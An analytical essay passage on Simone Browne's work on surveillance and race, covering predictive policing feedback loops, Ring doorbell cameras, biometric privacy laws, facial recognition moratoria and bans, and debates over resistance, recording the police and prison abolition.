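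PredPol claimed on its website, which Cy X quotes, that its software used no personal, ethnic or socio-economic information and so removed any possibility of civil rights violations. A simple example shows why that doesn't follow. Two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a week, and each patrol discovers two of them. North happens to start with twice as many patrols, so the police record twice as many offences there. After the first week, they move five more patrols to North because the records show more crime.

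| | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Offences recorded in North | Offences recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Week 2 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

North now appears to have five times as much crime as South, although the two are still identical. If the police had left the patrols where they were, the records would have kept showing twice as much crime in North and seemed to justify the original decision. This can happen even if the software has no information about race. If most of North's residents are Black, the police will stop more Black people, and the records will appear to justify those stops.

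This objection is strongest for offences that police discover themselves. It applies less to forecasts built on burglary reports, because victims usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. It still applies somewhat, since people who distrust the police may not call them.

The same thing can happen to individuals. Bryant's article describes research by Sarah Brayne, then Browne's colleague in sociology at Texas, who observed and interviewed 75 officers and civilian staff of the Los Angeles Police Department. Some divisions gave people points for violent criminal history, arrests, parole or probation, and police stops, a system one officer called "just math". Officers were more likely to stop people with high scores, and each stop added another point, so a person's risk rating could rise even if officers found nothing.

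Brayne nevertheless told Bryant that the police should use new technology to reduce crime and direct their resources, but should introduce it more slowly and study what works. That seems reasonable, as long as the evaluation doesn't rely on the same records as the software. In the example above, an evaluator who counted recorded offences would conclude that the forecasts were excellent. A survey asking residents of both districts about crime would be a better check. Brayne also found that managers tended to love the systems, while many officers on the street distrusted them because the systems tracked officers too.

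Los Angeles dropped the points programme in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, took over part of its technology and staff. Browne had made a similar prediction to Wood about Geofeedia, the social media monitoring company, saying that if it had gone, "another company will pop up and fill in that gap".

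### From a 1969 patent to Ring

Browne's history of the doorbell camera starts with Marie Van Brittan Brown, a Black nurse in Queens, New York, who often worked nights. In 1966 Brown and her husband Albert, an electronics technician, designed a home security system with closed-circuit television, an intercom and a remote-controlled door, and they received a patent for it in 1969. Browne told Garcia-Rojas that Brown was responding to crime at a time when the police response was "quite lax". Browne also showed the patent to her 2020 class.

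She also noted that later patents, including some for video doorbells, cite the Browns' design. That is firmer evidence of a historical link than she offers for the lantern laws, but it doesn't prove that modern engineers built on the Browns' work, because patents also cite earlier inventions that are merely similar. The example makes her position harder to caricature, because Brown had good reason to want to see who was outside her door, as do many people who buy doorbell cameras today.

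The biggest change is in who else can use the pictures. *Seeing Like a Doorbell*, Ng's critical essay in an architecture journal, describes Ring, the Amazon company that had about ten million doorbells in use in the United States by 2023. Its newer models offer face recognition, which may be handy for telling an owner that a relative is at the door, but the camera must also scan strangers' faces to check for a match. A feature called Search Party uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from cameras across a neighbourhood, and is on unless owners switch it off.

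Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers saw it as a step towards tracking people. Within days, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, whose licence-plate readers serve more than 5,000 police agencies. Ring said the project would have taken too much time and too many resources. It kept Community Requests, through which local police can ask owners for footage. According to Ng, Ring's founder wrote in a leaked email to staff that the technology behind Search Party could help "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The email suggests broader ambitions than finding dogs, but it doesn't show that Ring is already using Search Party to look for people.

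Neighbours can also put people under suspicion without the police. Ng cites MIT researchers who studied about 850,000 Los Angeles posts on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing alerts and video. Strangers knocking on doors were the second most common topic, after parcel theft. One user posted a picture of a man who had knocked instead of ringing the bell and commented, "Seems shady to me". The researchers judged him harmless, and found that such suspicion often fell on people of color. Ng also discusses people shot after knocking or ringing at the wrong house, but the essay doesn't show that a camera contributed to any of the shootings.

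Doorbell cameras have become a main subject of Browne's recent talks, for which only announcements are available. Villanova University's *The Waterhouse Family Institute for the Study of Communication and Society* lists her April 2025 lecture as "On Doorbells, MTurks and Algorithmic Landscapes". She planned to start with doorbell cameras and porch-piracy laws, which punish the theft of delivered parcels, and then discuss how data collection in prisons strengthens the state, the police and corporations. Syracuse University announced her 2026 lecture as "And Bells On: Surveillance, and the Ring of Carceral Data Collection", and Ohio State University advertised a talk on doorbell cameras and the artists who respond to them.

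The announcements don't explain how she connects doorbell cameras to prison. One plausible link is that cameras supply the evidence, the new laws make a petty theft a more serious offence, and the convicted thief goes to a prison that collects yet more data. To make that case, she would need figures on how many people go to prison because of doorbell footage. It is also unclear how well the cameras prevent theft. The Pulitzer Center describes a study in which the criminologist Ben Stickle watched 67 videos of parcel thefts and saw many thieves look straight into the lens. The cameras didn't deter those thieves, but the videos can't show how many other people saw a camera and walked away.

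The Villanova talk was also to cover the people whose work keeps these systems running. Browne planned to discuss *Amazon* (2022), an installation by the artist Danielle Dean about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where businesses pay scattered workers for small tasks. Much of what looks like automation depends on such workers, who may, for example, label images used to train software. Parcel theft is the stated reason for doorbell cameras, but on most days the strangers they record are delivery drivers. Nguyen and Zelickson interviewed drivers and doorbell owners across the United States for *At the Digital Doorstep* and found that customers use the cameras to manage the drivers.

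## Regulation, refusal and recording the police

Browne ended her 2015 lecture at UC Davis by calling for critical biometric consciousness. In the organiser's report, this has four parts: informed public debate about biometric data, accountability for how governments and companies use it, knowledge of the history behind the technology, and people's intellectual property rights in data about their own bodies. The report doesn't explain how any of this would become law.

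In 2018 Browne told Bryant that shorter user agreements in plain language might help people understand what happens to their data. Someone who tries on bunny ears in Snapchat, for example, gives the company access to measurements of their face. Browne asks her students how long companies store such data and how they share it. She also asked who owns information that comes from a human body, but left the question open.

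A readable agreement helps only if people can refuse it, and Browne pointed out that many people see Facebook as a necessity. Her colleague Sarah Brayne raised a bigger problem in the same article. People consent when a company collects their data, but that company, or whoever gets the data next, may use it for something else. Browne gave Wood the example of GEDmatch, a website where people had uploaded their DNA profiles to find relatives. In 2019, a forensics company with close ties to police bought the site. No agreement could have warned the early users about the sale, because nobody knew about it yet. Rules on later use would protect them better, so accountability seems a more important demand than plain language.

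### Owning body data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 suggests what Browne's demands might look like as law. It covers both of the questions she puts to her students. A company must publish a schedule for deleting fingerprints and face scans, and must delete them within three years of its last dealings with the person. With a few exceptions, such as a warrant, it can't share them without consent. It also needs written consent to collect them. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the rules negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognised people in users' photographs. In 2024 Illinois weakened the penalties by limiting each person to one payment, however many times a company had scanned them.

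The Illinois act doesn't make people the owners of their body data, and they are probably better off that way. If a face scan were ordinary property, its owner could sell or license it, so a social media company could add a clause to its terms and most users would sign their rights away with a click. Under the act, a company can't sell someone's face scan even if that person agrees. From Browne's point of view, though, the act has a serious gap because it exempts government agencies, including the police.

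Levendowski (2022), in *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law*, proposes using existing copyright law against companies that sell face searches. Some of them build their databases by copying profile pictures from the internet without permission, which is normally copyright infringement. Their defense is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and they compare themselves to search engines, which have often relied on it successfully. Levendowski replies that they are more like private subscription services, which courts rarely excuse, and that scraping harms a growing market for licensed photographs. An advantage of her plan is that it doesn't require waiting for Congress or the companies to act.

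But copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it protects selfies much better than pictures taken by friends. It wouldn't have helped Robert Williams, the Detroit man whose wrongful arrest began with a match to his driver's licence photo, because the state already had that picture. A company with enough money could also buy licences for people's photos and keep using them.

### Pauses, bans and the law in 2026

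In June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, three large companies backed away from police face recognition. IBM said it would stop its research, and Amazon and Microsoft announced pauses, according to Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020). *Defund Facial Recognition*, an advocate's essay from that summer, points out that Microsoft had dismissed the idea of a moratorium less than six months earlier.

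Amazon's pause covered police use of its face recognition service, Rekognition, but not its Ring doorbells. That October, in *The Feds Are Watching*, an essay for the magazine LEVEL, Browne criticised Amazon for sharing Ring footage with police and wrote that companies and governments often try to undermine resistance "through reform". The essay doesn't mention the pause, but the pause fits her complaint, since Amazon could take credit for withdrawing one product while police went on using another.

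The companies had written their promises on facial recognition themselves, so they could also interpret them. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Three years later the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied that this broke the moratorium, according to the reading list for Harvard Kennedy School's *A Discussion with Deborah Raji*. According to the same list, Ring ended the feature police used to request footage through its Neighbors app, though police can now ask owners again through Community Requests. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office, and said this was consistent with its promise to give up "general-purpose" facial recognition.

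Browne may well support a ban on facial recognition, but she doesn't directly endorse one, or a moratorium, in the three sources discussed here. She told Wood in September 2020 that "people are asking for a pause", which reports other people's demand. Her reason, that the technology operates in a system where Black people are already criminalised, suggests that she sympathised. It would also justify something longer than a pause, because a year of better engineering wouldn't change that system. The Intercept's summary of her event with Klein and Zuboff mentions activists' victories against facial recognition but attributes no call for a ban to her, and she doesn't make one in the LEVEL essay.

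Ali was much blunter in *Ban Face Recognition*, calling the company pauses a "surface-level political tactic" and demanding a ban on the technology. Tawana Petty, a Detroit organiser, also wants a ban on police and government use. But in The Leadership Conference's *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, she reluctantly concludes that most predominantly Black cities are unlikely to pass one, especially those struggling with crime. New Orleans activists won restrictions but later saw them weakened. If Petty is right, the cities whose residents have the most to fear from false matches may not be the first to outlaw face searches. She suggests a moratorium where a ban is out of reach.

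The best-known laws restrict different people and leave different gaps:

| Law | Who has to obey it | Main restriction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon, ordinances (2020) | City agencies and private businesses | No face recognition by the city, or by businesses in places open to the public | Doesn't bind federal agents |
| Illinois biometric privacy act (2008) | Private companies | Written consent, deletion deadlines and no sale of biometric data | Exempts police and other government agencies |
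| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public authorities | No untargeted scraping of faces, and no live police face recognition in public, with exceptions | Police can still search recorded footage |

At the end of the programme, Wood described Portland's ban and mentioned a chain of convenience stores that had used face recognition to decide whether to unlock the door for a customer. The ban applied to the stores but not to people unlocking their own phones. But a city can't stop federal immigration agents from scanning residents' faces in the street with an app such as Mobile Fortify.

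The European prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Their exceptions let police use live face recognition to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, usually with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The act also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not at borders, where Browne worried about its use. Border systems and searches of recorded footage come under the act's rules for high-risk AI. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

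Levendowski wrote in 2022 that a US federal ban "remains elusive". More recent proposals in Congress address how agencies get data. In *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, the voting rights organiser LaTosha Brown (2026) urges Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would restrict warrantless searches and government purchases of sensitive personal data. Restricting purchases is sensible, since a rule against collecting data achieves little if an agency can buy the same data from a broker.

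### Who can refuse

Browne is also interested in whether people can refuse to have their bodies "turned into data." She told Bryant that they often can't. Someone who needs a green card to live permanently in the United States, for example, has to give fingerprints or a face print. She contrasted people who can't refuse, such as prisoners, with nightclub guests who choose to have a chip put under their skin so they can enter the VIP area and pay for drinks. A Wisconsin company that "encouraged" its employees to have chips implanted fell between these extremes. Browne said she was using the word "encouraged" lightly, presumably because it is hard to refuse an employer.

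The law could protect the Wisconsin employees by requiring their employer to offer an ordinary key card as an alternative and forbidding any penalty for choosing it. The green card is a harder case because a government has a legitimate interest in knowing that the person who arrives at the border is the one it admitted, and Browne doesn't suggest another way to check. She could more easily argue for limits on what the government does with the fingerprints afterwards.

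Even people with a real choice can't fully control data about themselves. Browne told Bryant that people who have never joined Facebook may still appear there in friends' group photographs. In SFPC's account of her 2020 class, some students said friends had posted pictures of them while they were taking a break from social media. The friends used a hashtag instead of tagging a profile, which still left a searchable collection of pictures.

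American Artist, who taught the class with Browne, made a similar point about DNA. Relatives who send samples to an ancestry company reveal a good deal about family members who refuse. Investigators can upload a DNA profile from a crime scene to a site such as GEDmatch and find a relative of the suspect, such as a second cousin. They then use birth and marriage records to build a family tree, narrow it down by age, sex and address, and test whoever is left. Police in California used this method in 2018 to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer and rapist who hadn't uploaded his own DNA.

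That case also shows why some people will want police to have access. But one person's consent isn't enough when the data describes a whole family. Individual ownership has the same weakness, because each cousin would own a sample that reveals something about the others. A legislature would have to decide which crimes justify a search, and Browne's demand for public debate is especially relevant to that decision.

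### Hiding, and watching back

People with no legal right to refuse surveillance have often found ways to evade it. Browne's term "dark sousveillance" adapts the engineer Steve Mann's "sousveillance", which means watching from below, as when citizens film the police. She told Garcia-Rojas that she wanted to criticise Mann's idea with "critical generosity". AAIHS's *Mapping Resistance to Surveillance* describes dark sousveillance as "a watching-the-watchers", but for Browne it also includes hiding from them.

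Harriet Jacobs, one of the examples in the LEVEL essay, did both. She escaped from slavery in North Carolina in 1835 and hid for almost seven years in a garret above her grandmother's house. The garret was nine feet long, seven feet wide and at most three feet high. Through a hole about an inch across, she watched her children and listened to slave catchers making plans. She also wrote letters to the man who claimed to own her and had a friend post them from cities such as New York and Boston, so that he would look for her in the wrong place.

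Browne's examples from the civil rights movement are more collective. Activists in the 1960s used flat-rate long-distance telephone lines to get around local switchboard operators, who often blocked their calls or told the police and white vigilantes what they had overheard. Staff at the other end sent help and compiled reports of threats, firebombings and arrests. They passed these to lawyers and journalists, and also to the Justice Department and the FBI, which they asked for protection even though the FBI was listening in on the lines.

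*Race Surveillance Resistance*, a law article about Baltimore, argues that Black residents with few legal remedies against police surveillance can draw hope and inspiration from resistance under slavery. The telephone network seems a better model for them than Jacobs's garret. Jacobs had to deceive one man and the people he hired, but a face search can compare a suspect with millions of photographs at once. Few people can hide from that for long, and those who can may include someone who has hurt others. An organised group can share warnings, find lawyers and collect evidence. The Carver Museum announced that Browne's June 2025 lecture would include "community-based tactics" for protecting data.

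She also looks to artists for help. In 2022 she curated an exhibition of five artists at her university, and her text for Christian-Green Gallery's *Not Only Will I Stare* (2022) describes their strategies as "invention, disruption, refusal, and care". The *Encrypt Me Quilt* (2020) is a good example of what interests her. It is by Mother Cyborg, the Detroit artist and technology teacher Diana Nucera, whom she interviewed that year in *How Do You Fight a System That Commodifies Love?* The quilt is a yard square, with four large orange diamonds in an X on a bright yellow ground. Pale pink letters mark the beginning and end of a message in PGP, a program that scrambles text so only the intended reader can unscramble it. Between them, a curtain of pink sequins half hides a jumble of letters and numbers. A viewer can tell there is a message but can't read it, like someone who intercepts an encrypted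 email.

The quilt explains encryption well but doesn't encrypt anything. Browne told Tzanis (2022), in *Simone Browne showcases conversation between Black studies, surveillance*, that when people learn to see differently, they can loosen the hold of surveillance as "the operating system of our lives". That may happen, but it is hard to test. In Navaroli's *Through to Thriving*, a podcast episode with the artist Mimi Ọnụọha, a speaker doubts that an artist will be "hammering out bans on facial recognition". The Italian artist Paolo Cirio came closer to doing this than most artists. According to Dark Data (2021), he used face recognition on the police in his work *Capture* and launched a campaign for a European ban that collected 50,000 signatures. The EU's AI Act is narrower than the ban he wanted.

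### Can a camera help?

Browne has doubted that "a camera will save us from the camera". In the LEVEL essay she criticised companies for selling dashcams as protection against the police, and mentioned an iPhone shortcut that people can start by telling Siri they are being pulled over. She wrote that these products might reduce harm "or at least record" it, but that they also encourage people to believe that collecting more data will keep them safe.

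The death of Sandra Bland supports her doubt. In 2015, a Texas trooper stopped Bland, a Black woman, for failing to signal a lane change and threatened her with a stun gun while his dashcam recorded. Bland filmed part of the encounter on her phone. Being recorded did not stop the trooper from arresting her, and three days later she died in jail. American Artist later made a chatbot to tell people about her case and police violence, and named it *Sandy Speaks* after videos Bland had posted before her arrest.

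A recording can still matter a lot afterwards. Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, who was seventeen, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck, and her video helped convict the officer of murder. Browne doesn't deny this value. She told Ideas on Fire that recording with a phone can be a way of "looking back", and she thought residents of Flint needed to watch their politicians. Her two views are compatible if what matters is who is being watched and who controls the footage. Frazier chose to publish her video, whereas a Ring owner's footage is stored on Amazon's servers, and police may be able to get it with a warrant even if the owner refuses. Protest videos can also expose the protesters, since police can search the footage for faces, tattoos and T-shirts.

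### Reform and a world without prisons

On the podcast, Browne said she wanted a world "without prisons". This is hard to reconcile with her call for accountability, which seems to require courts, regulators and police forces that follow rules. But abolitionists can support some laws in the meantime. In LEVEL's *So You’re Thinking about Becoming an Abolitionist* (2020), the organiser Mariame Kaba describes abolition as both a "political vision" and a "practical organizing strategy". Many abolitionists judge a reform by whether it leaves the police with more or less power. A ban on face searches and a deadline for deleting data both pass that test easily. An official certificate for unbiased software probably fails it, because the police would have a better tool and a reason to use it more often.

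The harder disagreement is about what should replace the police. Browne recommends mutual-aid groups and Not911, an app by formerly incarcerated software engineers that offers alternatives to calling the emergency services. She concedes that such tools "could be imperfect, for now". They might work well for someone in a mental health crisis, but she doesn't explain who would look for a murderer. People in dangerous neighbourhoods can reasonably want an answer before they give up the police, who do solve some murders. Marie Van Brittan Brown designed her security system partly because the police in Queens were doing too little.

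Supporters of regulated police use can point to Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Under it, police can't arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because a witness picked that person from a line-up straight after a match. They need independent evidence before they hold the line-up, which addresses the way a face search can mislead a witness. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Williams got these rules by suing, much as the women at O'Hare had challenged their searches in court.

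Written rules don't stop officers who have access to a database from misusing it. *Flock Is The New Tool Of Choice For Cops* (Cushing, 2026) cites a report by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, on officers who used licence-plate readers to stalk romantic interests, with at least fourteen reported cases in recent years. Officers would face the same temptation with a face database. Police forces that want to keep face searches should therefore have to log every one and let outsiders inspect the logs. With those checks, the case for a search is fairly strong when detectives have a picture of someone committing a serious crime and must find other evidence before an arrest. It is much weaker for scanning a crowd at a protest, where most people aren't suspected of anything.
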